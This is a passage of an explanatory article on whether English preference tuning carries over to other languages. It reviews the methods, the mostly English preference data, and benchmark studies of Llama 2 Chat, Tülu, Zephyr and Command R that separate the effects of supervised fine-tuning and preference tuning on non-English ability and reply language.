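# Does English preference tuning carry over to other languages, and can it lower performance there?

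## What is preference tuning, and what would it mean for it to carry over?

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Developers turn it into a chat model, such as ChatGPT, by training it first on examples of good answers and then on judgements of which answer is better. The second step is called preference tuning. Most of the judgements are about English answers, but people use the models in many languages. A model uses the same parameters (its adjustable numbers) for every language, so training it on English can also change what it writes in Swahili or Korean, for better or worse, even if nobody planned it.

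### Three stages of training

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the method that later chat models broadly follow. They trained InstructGPT at OpenAI, starting from the company's GPT-3. One of their test prompts was a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece.

In pre-training, developers run the model over a huge body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its parameters until it predicts the next word or piece of a word well. The result is called a base model. Given the frog prompt, GPT-3 produced more writing assignments in French instead of a story, including one about a young man's adventure in a distant era. That is a reasonable guess at what would come next on a web page. Languages differ in how much text is available for pre-training. English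 is a high-resource language, with vast amounts of text, while Swahili and Telugu are low-resource languages, with little.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes next. People write example answers to sample prompts, and developers train the model to reproduce those answers word by word. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this step. For a prompt like the frog one, the example answer would be a story.

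Then comes preference tuning. Suppose the SFT model writes two frog stories, one in French and one in English, and an annotator picks the French one. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer together form a preference pair. After training on many such comparisons, InstructGPT answered the real prompt with a French story about a lost and exhausted frog. (Ouyang and colleagues hand-picked the prompt for display, though not the answer.)

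According to Lambert's (2025) textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, SFT broadly teaches the question-and-answer format, while preference tuning works on style and on qualities that are hard to write down as rules. A preference pair compares whole answers and, unlike the model answers used in SFT, includes an example of what to avoid. Many developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics.

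### Reward models and the KL penalty

During training a model can write far more answers than people can read. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The usual link between scores and human choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, where r stands for the score:

P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If the French frog story scores 2 and the English one scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that an annotator prefers the French story. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the choices people made as probable as possible. Training does this by minimizing a loss, which for one pair is −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). With these scores, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the French story and 1.31 if they chose the English one. InstructGPT's annotators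 ranked 4 to 9 answers at a time, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs.

The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the model that training would ideally produce. So a reward model could score every Telugu answer lower than every English one and still be useful in Telugu, provided it ranks answers to the same Telugu prompt correctly.

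Online preference tuning puts the reward model to work. The language model writes new answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximise is

average reward − β × KL(tuned model, starting model)

The KL (Kullback-Leibler) term is the average of log(p/p₀) over the answers the tuned model writes, where p and p₀ are the probabilities of an answer under the tuned model and the starting model. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and β sets the strength of this penalty. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it was fitted on, and without it the language model drifts towards text that gets a high reward but reads badly.

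Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm used to train InstructGPT, uses an extra network to estimate the expected reward and reinforces answers that beat the estimate. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) instead draws several answers to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the mean reward of the others, so it doesn't need the extra network. If two answers earn rewards of 3 and 1, training makes the first more likely, with a weight of +2, and the second less likely, with a weight of −2. Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) chose RLOO for the multilingual experiments in *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* partly because it needs less computation than PPO.

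Both the reward and the penalty are averages over the training prompts. If those prompts are all in English, the objective does not measure how the model responds to Swahili prompts, and the penalty does not directly limit how much those responses change.

### Direct Preference Optimization

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model and without writing new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution: the ideal model's probability for an answer is the starting model's probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned round, the equation gives the reward as β × log(p/p₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Since both answers in a pair share a prompt, that term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a loss on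 the language model itself:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log(p(chosen)/p₀(chosen)) − log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected)) ] )

The two frog stories can illustrate this with invented numbers. The starting model gives the French story a log-probability of −40 and the English one −38, so the English story starts out about seven times as likely. Before training, p equals p₀, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is −log σ(0) = 0.69. After some updates, the French story's log-probability has risen by 3 to −37, and the English story's has fallen by 5 to −43. The difference between these two changes is 8, so with β = 0.1 the loss is −log σ(0.8) = 0.37.

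DPO also weights each pair by how wrong the implied ranking still is, so a pair changes the model less as the ranking improves. Here the weight is σ(−0.8) = 0.31, down from 0.5 at the start. With β = 0.5, the same gap would already reduce the weight to 0.02, which is how a large β keeps the tuned model near its starting point. The loss depends only on the gap, so it would still be 0.37 if the French story had fallen to −41 and the English one to −47, even though the chosen answer would then be less likely than before.

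### Why the data is mostly English

Preference data depends on who supplies the prompts and who judges the answers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Most prompts came from users of OpenAI's service. An automatic classifier marked about 96% of the data as English, and the researchers thought the true share might be 99% or higher. The researchers generally told contractors to skip prompts requiring expertise they lacked, though contractors sometimes used a translation service for simple instructions in foreign languages.

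Newer collections use the same filter. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, contains 40,476 human-judged samples. For the general part, 57% of annotators were in the United States and another 28% in Britain or Canada, and they had to flag and skip any task that needed fluency in a language other than English. A separate vendor with its own fluent annotators handled the multilingual part, which has 8,063 samples in 13 languages. Of these, 30% are in Chinese and 2.1%, or about 170, are in Indonesian.

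Wang and colleagues compare nine general-purpose preference datasets, and all but two are English-only. The exceptions are their own dataset and Open Assistant, from 2023. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), Zhang, Milli and colleagues describe current preference datasets as "almost exclusively in English", and they released 233,319 comparisons by annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to help fill the gap. A public release of data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two chatbots' answers, is more mixed because visitors write their own prompts. *mR3* (2025) counts 126 languages in it, with English at 52%, Polish at 10%, Russian at 7% and Chinese at 5%. The other 122 languages make up about a quarter of the data.

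Other preference datasets are small. *MENLO* (2025), from Meta, has 6,423 pairs across 47 language varieties, or about 137 per variety. *IndoPref* (2025) covers only Indonesian and lists its small number of annotators among its limitations.

Hourly pay does not look like the main obstacle to collecting preference data in other languages. The annotation platform Outlier advertises up to $7.50 an hour for Telugu speakers in *Bring Your Voice to AI Training* and up to $11 for Malay speakers in *Fluent in Malay?*. At the top Telugu rate, collecting three judgements on each of 10,000 pairs, at ten minutes per judgement, would take 5,000 hours and cost $37,500 before the platform's fee. A large company can afford that for one language. But for every further language it must pay again, find and screen fluent annotators, and check work that its own staff may not be able to read. Dang and colleagues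 call human annotation in many languages expensive and slow, and high-quality preference data "virtually non-existent" in many of them. It is cheaper to translate English pairs or have models generate new ones.

Data described as English can also include other languages. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024) ran language detection on the SFT data of Tülu 2, a chat model intended to be English, and found that about 13% of the examples were in other languages. In UltraChat, another popular SFT dataset, the figure was 0.1%. Two models described as tuned in English may therefore have been trained on very different amounts of another language, such as Korean.

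### Four things that can carry over

Someone who says that English preference tuning carries over to Korean may mean that people like the model's Korean answers better than before, that it still does as well on Korean tests, that it still replies in Korean, or that it refuses the same requests and expresses the same values as in English. A model can meet some of these criteria and fail others.

To test whether tuning has improved a model's answers, researchers give the same prompts to the model before and after tuning and have a judge, often another language model, pick the better answer. Dang and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo as the judge on 200 prompts per language, shuffled the order of the two answers and allowed ties. The win-rate is the share of comparisons that the tuned model wins. When ties are allowed, a win-rate below 50% can still be a gain. For example, if the tuned model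 wins 92 of 200 comparisons, loses 72 and ties 36, it wins 46% and loses 36%, so its net win-rate, wins minus losses, is +10 points. With 200 prompts, that figure has a margin of error of roughly 12 points either way, so a result for a single language needs caution and is less reliable than an average over twenty languages. Language-model judges also tend to favour longer answers.

Researchers measure ability with standard tests that have known right answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several of them, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, and called this loss of ability an "alignment tax". Dang and colleagues ask whether there is a multilingual alignment tax. The tests Ryan and colleagues used include TyDiQA, where the model must extract an answer from a paragraph in one of nine languages, and Belebele, which has the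 same 900 multiple-choice questions in 122 language variants. On Belebele, they looked only at the probability the model assigned to the letters A to D. A model can do well on this and still write poor Telugu, so a score that stays the same after tuning is not evidence of how well the model writes.

Language confusion means replying in the wrong language. To measure it, Marchisio and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, run a language detector on every line of each answer. The line-level pass rate is the share of answers in which all lines are in the language the user wanted. It doesn't measure quality, so fluent nonsense in the right language passes. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same measure. Language confusion is a concern with English preference tuning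 because a pair whose prompt and answers are all in English can't teach a model to match the user's language. Wang and colleagues, who used multilingual data, told their annotators to mark down answers in the wrong language.

To test whether refusals carry over, researchers translate harmful requests and count how many the model declines in each language, ideally alongside harmless requests that it should answer. Values are harder to test. Ryan and colleagues used GlobalOpinionsQA, a collection of 2,556 questions from international surveys, and compared the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers with the shares of people who chose them in each country. This measures how closely the model matches a country's respondents, not how it behaves in the country's language. A model may move away from Jordanian opinion without behaving any differently in Arabic. It is also unclear whether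 values should carry over. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found wide disagreement within each country about which chatbot answer was best.

### The two claims

One claim is that English preference tuning helps in other languages. If annotators reward answers that do what the user asked, and the model represents "do what the user asked" in much the same way across languages, then the tuning should also improve answers in languages the annotators never saw. Ouyang and colleagues raised this possibility early on, after noticing that InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages even though its data was almost entirely English. They did not measure how often it did so, and they noted that it often replied in English.

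The opposing claim is that English tuning lowers performance in other languages. Every update changes parameters that all languages share, and if the model gets worse at Bengali, rewards and penalties based only on English prompts won't reflect it. On this view, the languages with the least pre-training text are the most vulnerable.

Both claims can be true, for different languages or different measures. They also depend on which model the tuned model is compared with. A comparison between a finished chat model and its base model, like the early ones of Meta's Llama 2 Chat, measures the combined effect of SFT and preference tuning. Isolating the effect of preference tuning requires a comparison with the SFT model.

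## How does Llama 2 Chat compare with its base model outside English?

Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each size came as a base model and a chat version built from it, Llama 2 Chat. Anyone could download both, so researchers could run the same test before and after tuning. Outside English, the chat versions did worse than the base models on some tests of ability and better on others, mostly by a few points. The language of the replies changed far more. In one benchmark, the largest base model responded to Korean prompts only in Korean, while its chat version never answered fully in Korean.

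### What Meta trained the models on

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a pre-training corpus of 2 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Language-detection software classed 89.70% of the corpus as English and found no language for another 8.38%, partly because that portion includes program code. The 26 other languages listed share the remaining 1.9%. German has the most, at 0.17%, while Korean has 0.06% and Romanian 0.03%. The list includes only languages with at least 0.005%, and Arabic, Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and Telugu are not on it. Even Romanian's 0.03% would be 600 million tokens if documents are about equally long in every language.

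Meta collected 27,540 examples from its own annotators for SFT and more than 1.4 million comparisons for preference tuning. Touvron and colleagues give no language breakdown for this data, but they write that the chat model "predominantly concentrated on English-language data". The data was probably not all English, because annotators sometimes switched to another language when writing prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers.

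Preference tuning took five rounds. In most of them Meta used rejection sampling, in which the model writes several answers to a prompt, the reward model picks the best one, and the model trains on that answer much as it would in SFT. Meta added PPO only in the last round. The third round made the model worse at writing rhyming poems, and Meta fixed this by bringing back the best answers from earlier rounds. Meta did all its testing in English, so it could notice this loss but could easily have missed a similar one in Romanian.

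Touvron and colleagues warned that the chat model's performance in languages other than English was "fragile", mainly because of the shortage of non-English text in pre-training, and they listed use in those languages as out of scope. Tests of Llama 2 Chat in Bengali or Romanian therefore measured performance that Meta had not promised. The tests still matter because Meta could not control what language people used the model in, and the 7-billion-parameter chat version alone had almost a million downloads a month, according to Ryan and colleagues.

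### Reading tests in nine languages

Ryan and colleagues compared the 7-billion-parameter models in Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. They used the reading tests TyDiQA and Belebele.

On TyDiQA, Llama 2 Chat did worse than the base model in most of the languages, including Bengali, where it was 12.7% worse. The model has to copy an answer out of a passage, and each prompt included one solved example. For example, one Indonesian passage is about the church councils of Carthage, and the question is where they took place. The correct answer is "kota Kartago di Afrika" (the city of Carthage in Africa). A small classifier marks the model's answer, based largely on the words it shares with the reference answer.

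On Belebele, Llama 2 Chat did not score significantly lower than its base model in any of the nine languages. Small losses are still possible, because with 900 questions per language, chance alone can shift the gap between two models by a few points.

The two results are compatible, because TyDiQA requires the model to write an answer and Belebele does not. Suppose tuning made the model more likely to reply in English. If it answered an Indonesian question with "The city of Carthage", the classifier would probably mark it wrong because it shares no words with the Indonesian reference answer, even though the model had understood the passage. The same model's Belebele score would not fall, since the researchers looked only at the probabilities of the letters A to D. Extra words could also lower a TyDiQA score. In a separate test by Ryan and colleagues, the chat version of Qwen, a Chinese model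 family, began with an explanation and hit the ten-token limit before giving its answer. It did much better with a limit of 100 tokens and its usual chat format. So Llama 2 Chat's lower TyDiQA score does reflect fewer usable short answers, but it may overstate how much understanding the model lost.

Ryan and colleagues attribute the drop to English-only SFT data. For Llama 2 Chat this is an educated guess, because Meta has not published the data. They infer it from Meta's focus on English and from other chat models whose data is better known.

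### Six tests in Romanian

Masala, Ilie-Ablachim and colleagues (2024), in *OpenLLM-Ro*, built a set of Romanian language models and tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models for comparison. They used Romanian translations of six common English tests:

| Test | What the model has to do | Base | Chat | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | Answer school science questions | 33.85 | 34.92 | +1.07 |
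| MMLU | Answer exam questions in many subjects | 30.93 | 32.37 | +1.44 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoid common misconceptions | 44.36 | 45.38 | +1.02 |
| GSM8k | Solve arithmetic word problems | 1.37 | 2.05 | +0.68 |
| Winogrande | Choose which of two nouns fits a gap | 56.43 | 54.26 | −2.17 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation | 46.98 | 44.52 | −2.46 |
| Average | | 35.65 | 35.58 | −0.07 |

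In Romanian, the chat model's average is only 0.07 points below the base model's (last row) because its gains and losses nearly cancel out. It gains a total of 4.21 points across four tests and loses 4.63 across the other two, HellaSwag and Winogrande. The comparison therefore depends on the choice of tests, and without those two the chat model is ahead by about a point on average.

It also helps to subtract what a model would score by guessing. Winogrande offers two choices, so guessing gets 50%. The base model scores 6.4 points above that and the chat version 4.3, so the chat version has lost a third of the base model's advantage over guessing. HellaSwag offers four choices, so guessing gets 25%, and the chat version has lost about a ninth of the base model's advantage. The original English versions of HellaSwag and MMLU have more than 10,000 questions each, so the changes on those two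 tests are unlikely to be noise. The English versions of Winogrande and ARC have little more than a thousand each, so changes of one or two points on them could be noise.

Llama 2 Chat did better than its base model on tests made of questions but worse on tests in which the model completes text. Pre-training teaches a model to complete text, so some of this loss may occur whenever a base model is turned into a chat model. If so, the same loss should appear in English, and the language of the tuning data would have little to do with it.

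The Romanian tests can't show much of a decline from the base model to Llama 2 Chat, because the base model already scores so low on them. On MMLU, it scores 45.3 in English, according to Touvron and colleagues, but only six points above guessing in Romanian. On the Romanian GSM8k, it gets almost every question wrong. ChatGPT and a commercial translation program translated the tests, which adds more uncertainty because either model may be unable to answer a garbled question.

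Masala and colleagues also showed that a model of this size could score much higher in Romanian than Llama 2 Chat. They pre-trained the 7-billion-parameter base model further on a fifth of a 40-billion-token Romanian collection, which raised its average from 35.65 to 38.32. They then fine-tuned it on instructions translated into Romanian, which raised the average another 6.1 points, to 44.42, whereas Meta's whole tuning process had left the base model's average flat. The arithmetic benchmark GSM8k accounts for 2.6 of those 6.1 points. Its score rose from 2.17 to 17.59, and the translated data included mathematics problems. The other benchmarks account for the remaining 3.5 points.

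### Translation and factual knowledge

In Llama 2's weakest languages, the chat versions often translate slightly better than the base models. In *Could We Have Had Better Multilingual LLMs*, Diandaru, Susanto and colleagues (2024) had the models translate from English into 11 languages not on Meta's list, including Igbo, Javanese, Tagalog, Telugu and Welsh. They scored the results with BLEU, which rates a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. They regard translations scoring below 10 as almost useless.

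With one example translation in the prompt, the 7-billion-parameter chat version translated better than its base model in all 11 languages. The 13-billion-parameter version did so in eight. Scores rose from 0.56 to 3.72 for Igbo and from 3.15 to 5.92 for Javanese, but the translations were still useless. The 13-billion-parameter base model could translate at all well into only one of the 11 languages, Tagalog, and the chat version lowered that score from 16.10 to 13.82.

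With five examples in the prompt instead of one, the 7-billion-parameter chat version still outperformed its base model in nine of the 11 languages. At 13 billion parameters, the chat version was ahead in only three, level in one and behind in seven, though several of these gaps were tiny. One possible reason is that tuning helped the models identify the task, which the larger base model could already do from five examples. However, some of the difference between the chat and base models may come from the prompts, because the chat versions received written instructions, including an order not to add explanations, while the base models received only the example pairs.

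The evidence on factual knowledge points to a loss, though it comes from other models as well as Llama 2. In *Multilingual Pretraining and Instruction Tuning Improve Cross-Lingual Knowledge Alignment, But Only Shallowly*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) wrote multiple-choice questions in ten languages, such as which Egyptian governorate Alexandria is in. They examined Llama 2, Llama 2 Chat and several related models in a case study of Chinese. They conclude that instruction tuning lowers a model's factual scores, and that including other languages in the tuning data can reduce the drop.

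Gao and colleagues also tested whether new facts learned in English become available in other languages. They invented 400 places and assigned them to 20 invented continents. Then they trained the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat on the names in English and a second language, but gave half of the facts about which place is on which continent only in English. When they asked about those facts in the second language, counting only the ones the model got right in English, its accuracy was 12 percentage points above chance in French and 10.5 points above in Polish. In Hebrew, Japanese and Chinese it did no better than chance. The experiment gave a finished chat model additional training, so it doesn't compare Llama 2 Chat with its base model. It does show that Llama 2 Chat can learn a fact from English examples and still be almost entirely unable to use it in another language.

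### The language of the replies

Llama 2 Chat usually answers Romanian prompts in English. Masala and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter chat version on a Romanian translation of MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations. Only 21 of its 160 answers were in Romanian, and many of the others began with a few Romanian words before switching to English. When the researchers added an explicit request to answer in Romanian, the number rose to 43. Their own Romanian-tuned model gave all 160 answers in Romanian.

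Every answer in a language other than Romanian scored zero, and Llama 2 Chat averaged 0.80 out of 10. If 139 of the 160 answers scored zero, the 21 Romanian ones must have averaged about 6. Those may have been answers to the easier questions, so their average isn't a fair measure of the model's Romanian. But it suggests that the low overall score came mostly from replying in English, not from writing bad Romanian.

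This test did not include the base model, so it can't show whether tuning caused the problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* compares the base and chat models at 70 billion parameters. The paper, from the AI company Cohere, introduces the Language Confusion Benchmark, which covers 15 languages. In 2,600 of its prompts, the user expects an answer in the language of the prompt. In another 4,500, the user writes in English and asks for an answer in a different language, for example with the words "Reply in Turkish". The models wrote up to 100 tokens per answer. The main measure is the line-level pass rate, the share of answers in which every line is in the expected language. The language detector skipped lines of four words or fewer.

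An answer with nine Korean lines and one English line fails the line test, as does an answer entirely in English. Among the answers that pass, the word-level pass rate is the share with no stray foreign words or characters. This rate can mislead by itself. If a model gives 99 English answers and one perfect Arabic answer to 100 Arabic prompts, its word-level pass rate is 100%, though only 1% of its answers passed the line test. The researchers therefore also report the harmonic mean of the two rates, an average that stays close to the lower number and is 2% in this example.

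Over six languages (Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese), the average line-level pass rate was 98.5% for the base model and 6.0% for Llama 2 Chat. The next table shows all 15 languages for prompts in the user's own language, next to each language's share of the pre-training text:

| Language | Share of pre-training text (%) | Base pass rate (%) | Chat pass rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
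| English | 89.70 | 99.5 | 99.0 |
| Spanish | 0.13 | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| Portuguese | 0.09 | 95.8 | 91.0 |
| Russian | 0.13 | 100.0 | 88.9 |
| French | 0.16 | 96.5 | 87.7 |
| Italian | 0.11 | 98.0 | 72.0 |
| Indonesian | 0.03 | 91.9 | 62.0 |
| German | 0.17 | 92.9 | 59.0 |
| Turkish | under 0.005 | 98.7 | 33.0 |
| Vietnamese | 0.08 | 98.0 | 17.0 |
| Chinese | 0.13 | 93.6 | 10.5 |
| Japanese | 0.10 | 100.0 | 7.0 |
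| Hindi | under 0.005 | 98.9 | 1.0 |
| Arabic | under 0.005 | 100.0 | 0.3 |
| Korean | 0.06 | 100.0 | 0.0 |

The amount of pre-training text explains little of the difference between languages. Arabic and Hindi have almost none and did very badly, but Chinese has as much as Spanish and passed only 10.5% of the time, compared with 95.7% for Spanish. German has more than any other language except English, yet it did worse than Indonesian, which has less than a fifth as much. The alphabet doesn't explain the results either, since Russian did well, while Turkish and Vietnamese, which use the Latin alphabet, did badly. The prompts for different languages come from different collections, so small gaps in the table mean little. However, the Russian and Hindi prompts come from the same collection, and their pass rates differ by 88 points.

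The base model can score highly without answering the question, because it continues text, and the most likely continuation of a Korean question is more Korean. The French writing assignments that GPT-3 produced instead of a frog story would pass too. So the fall from 98.5% to 6.0% does not mean that tuning ruined a good Korean assistant. For many users, the chat version's English answer is more helpful than a list of Korean questions, though neither helps someone who can't read English.

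Meta attributed poor performance outside English mainly to a lack of pre-training text in other languages. That plausibly explains the low Romanian exam scores, but not why Llama 2 Chat replies in English. The base model had the same pre-training and kept to the user's language, so the English replies must have come from tuning.

The chat version kept some ability to write in these languages. When an English prompt explicitly requested another language, 21.2% of its Hindi answers and 12.4% of its Arabic answers passed, compared with 1.0% and 0.3% when the user wrote in Hindi or Arabic. Asking for Romanian doubled the number of Romanian answers. In the experiment by Diandaru and colleagues, the chat versions translated into Javanese and Igbo better than the base models did. Tuning seems more likely to have made English the default than to have erased the other languages. But the default was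 hard to override, and only 4.8% of answers passed even when the prompt explicitly requested Korean.

Meta's next generation had the same problem. For Llama 3, released in April 2024, the average over the same six languages fell from 94.7% for the 70-billion-parameter base model to 12.1% for the chat version. When asked in Japanese for an article about the effects of rowing, the chat version wrote a well-organised article in English. But tuning a chat model doesn't have to make it reply in English. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3.1, released three months later, reached 99.0% over all 15 languages, including 100% in Korean, which was close to GPT-4 Turbo's 99.3%. Llama 3.1 did worse when an English prompt requested another language, averaging 81.4% overall and 51.5% for Korean. The newest models in these results are from 2024, so the results can't be used to judge current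 ones.

### The missing model

These results can't isolate the effect of preference tuning on Llama 2 because, as Ryan and colleagues point out, Meta released the base model and the final chat model but not the SFT model in between. If the SFT model already answered Korean questions in English, then SFT caused this and preference tuning failed to correct it. If it answered in Korean, the likely cause of the switch to English would be the reward models or the prompts used in preference tuning.

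Even with the missing model, the effects of the two stages would be hard to separate, because rejection sampling is so similar to SFT. This is especially true of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated answers for rejection sampling, and the smaller models were trained on those answers. If it answered a Romanian prompt in English and the reward model gave the answer a high score, the smaller models would have learned to do the same. Other developers have released their models from before and after each stage, so the effects of SFT and preference tuning can be measured separately in those models.

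## Does the loss come from preference tuning or from the supervised stage before it?

In the experiments that separate the two stages, the supervised stage causes most of the loss. Supervised fine-tuning on English examples alone can make a model answer many Arabic or Korean questions in English, and adding a few hundred examples in other languages prevents most of this. English preference tuning then made the problem slightly worse in one model and barely changed it in another. It had a clearer effect on word choice in the first model, which used more English words in the middle of answers in other languages.

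### Three models with public SFT versions

Ryan and colleagues ran the reading tests TyDiQA and Belebele on three other 7-billion-parameter chat models whose SFT versions are public. Tülu 2 starts from the same base model as Llama 2 Chat, while Zephyr and Starling start from the base model Mistral 7B. GPT-4 made the preference judgements for all three.

| Chat model | Base model | SFT data | Preference tuning | TyDiQA after SFT | TyDiQA after both stages | Bengali TyDiQA after both stages |
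|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 | Llama 2 | Many sources, 13.1% not English | DPO on UltraFeedback | Up in most languages | Up in most languages | 8.2% worse |
| Starling | Mistral 7B | Many sources, not fully public | PPO on Nectar | Clear gains | Up in most languages | 0.8% worse |
| Zephyr | Mistral 7B | UltraChat, about 0.1% not English | DPO on UltraFeedback | Down in most languages | Significantly down in six of nine | 9.7% worse |

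Each model's overall gain or loss had already appeared after SFT. Zephyr had got worse in most languages before any preference tuning, and Ryan and colleagues attribute the other two models' gains largely to SFT. On Belebele, where the model only has to choose a letter, none of the three got significantly worse in any language, and most scores rose.

Differences in these models' training also suggest that the loss comes from SFT. Tülu and Zephyr both went through DPO on the same preference data, yet Tülu's TyDiQA score rose while Zephyr's fell, so the preference data can't explain the difference. Zephyr and Starling share a base model, so the base can't explain why Starling did better. Zephyr's most obvious difference from both is its SFT data. This comparison covers only three models, though, and their training settings also differ. Yi, a Chinese chat model that went through SFT but no preference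 tuning, also scored lower than its base model on TyDiQA in a few languages.

### The languages in the SFT data

Ryan and colleagues attribute the pattern to the languages in the SFT data. They ran two language detectors over every message and dropped those on which the detectors disagreed. Tülu's data contained 51 languages, including 23,293 messages in Korean, 9,137 in Russian and 3,761 in Indonesian. UltraChat had 4, 13 and 3 messages in those languages. Most of the other languages in Tülu's data came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared.

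Bengali seems to fit this explanation. Tülu's data had only 71 Bengali messages, or about one in 18,600, and UltraChat had none. Both models got worse at Bengali on TyDiQA.

But the amount of data in each language can't fully explain the gains. Tülu improved in all nine languages on Belebele, including Bengali, and in six on TyDiQA. Only four of the nine languages (English, Korean, Russian and Indonesian) are among the ten most common in its SFT data, so at least two of the TyDiQA gains were in languages with fewer than 3,761 messages each, under 0.3% of the total. If the language mix caused the gains, some of the benefit must have transferred between languages.

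The datasets also differ in ways unrelated to language. Tülu's mix includes Flan, which turns older language-processing datasets into instructions, while UltraChat consists of chat conversations. TyDiQA rewards short answers copied from a passage, so a model trained on long chatty replies could do worse in any language. Ryan and colleagues also found that when SFT helped in English, it often helped in other languages, which suggests part of the effect was general. They used finished models instead of training their own, and acknowledge that they could not test the effect of any single change in training.

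*Multi-SFT* (2026) comes closer to such a test. It trained nine models separately on an English dataset and on a multilingual version of the same data. Seven of the nine scored higher on multilingual tests after training on the multilingual version. On English tests, seven scored higher after training on the English version, though mostly by small margins. The two versions also differed in how their text was licensed, so language may not be the only difference between them. Still, the result supports the view that English-only SFT leaves some ability in other languages unused.

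SFT can also lower accuracy whatever language it is in. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models further SFT on worked solutions to mathematics problems. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on English problems fell from 86.2% to 74.1% after SFT in six languages, to 74.5% after SFT in English only, and to between 73.7% and 76.2% after SFT in each of five other languages alone. The researchers think the new examples overwrote some of Qwen3's earlier mathematics training. A base model has had no such training, so its loss could be smaller. Still, the result suggests that English data may not be the cause of every drop in a Bengali or Romanian score.

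The same multilingual SFT had a large benefit, raising the share of answers with reasoning in the problem's language from 39.8% to 99.4% in the five languages other than English.

### Tuning Command R one stage at a time

The clearest evidence on reply language is an experiment in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*. The researchers tuned the base version of Command R, Cohere's 35-billion-parameter model, in two ways. One version received English SFT and then English preference tuning. The other went through the same two stages with multilingual data added, most of it machine-translated, so that the SFT data was 90% English and the preference data was half English.

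The table gives results on the Language Confusion Benchmark. The line and word rates are the line-level and word-level pass rates. The word rate here counts only stray English words in languages that don't use the Latin alphabet.

| Model | Line rate, user writes in own language (%) | Word rate, user writes in own language (%) | Line rate, English request for another language (%) | Word rate, English request for another language (%) |
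|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R base model | 86.2 | 98.7 | 1.1 | 100.0 |
| After English SFT | 77.8 | 96.2 | 78.3 | 91.7 |
| After English SFT and preference tuning | 74.3 | 90.9 | 85.7 | 87.4 |
| After multilingual SFT | 98.3 | 95.5 | 78.2 | 90.0 |
| After multilingual SFT and preference tuning | 98.9 | 93.4 | 89.4 | 86.9 |

When users wrote in their own language, English tuning lowered the line rate by 11.9 points, 8.4 from SFT and 3.5 from preference tuning. Preference tuning had the larger effect on stray English words, lowering the word rate by 5.3 points, compared with 2.5 for SFT.

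Results for individual languages differ widely from the averages. English SFT cut the line rate from 94.9% to 54.1% in Arabic and from 94.2% to 66.7% in Korean, but raised it from 74.0% to 96.0% in Italian and from 72.2% to 89.0% in Indonesian. The rate can rise because the base model often translated a foreign-language prompt instead of answering it. SFT taught it to answer, and it usually answered Italian prompts in Italian.

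Most of the further loss from English preference tuning came from three languages. The line rate fell from 59.6% to 46.0% in Hindi, from 64.0% to 51.0% in Turkish and from 89.0% to 80.0% in Indonesian. It changed by less than four points in the other twelve languages, and hardly changed in Arabic. The size of each drop is uncertain because there were only 100 prompts in each of the three languages. The researchers found little variation across five runs of the benchmark on finished Command R models, but almost all of those models' answers passed. Repeating the test also doesn't show how much the results would change if they repeated the training.

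Multilingual SFT nearly eliminated replies in the wrong language, even though only a tenth of the data was multilingual. Multilingual preference tuning kept the line rate high but lowered the word rate from 95.5% to 93.4%. In Russian, the word rate fell from 99.0% to 91.8%, compared with 100% to 89.6% in the English-only version. So a model can reliably answer in Russian and still insert more English words after preference tuning, even when half the preference data is multilingual.

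The researchers suggest that the training method may be responsible, though they did not test this. As in the frog example, DPO can make both the chosen and the rejected answer less likely. If the words in the training answers become less likely, words rare or absent in those answers become relatively more likely. This explanation has a gap, because the word test looks for English words, and by this logic English preference tuning should make common English words less likely.

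### Why English requests for another language went better

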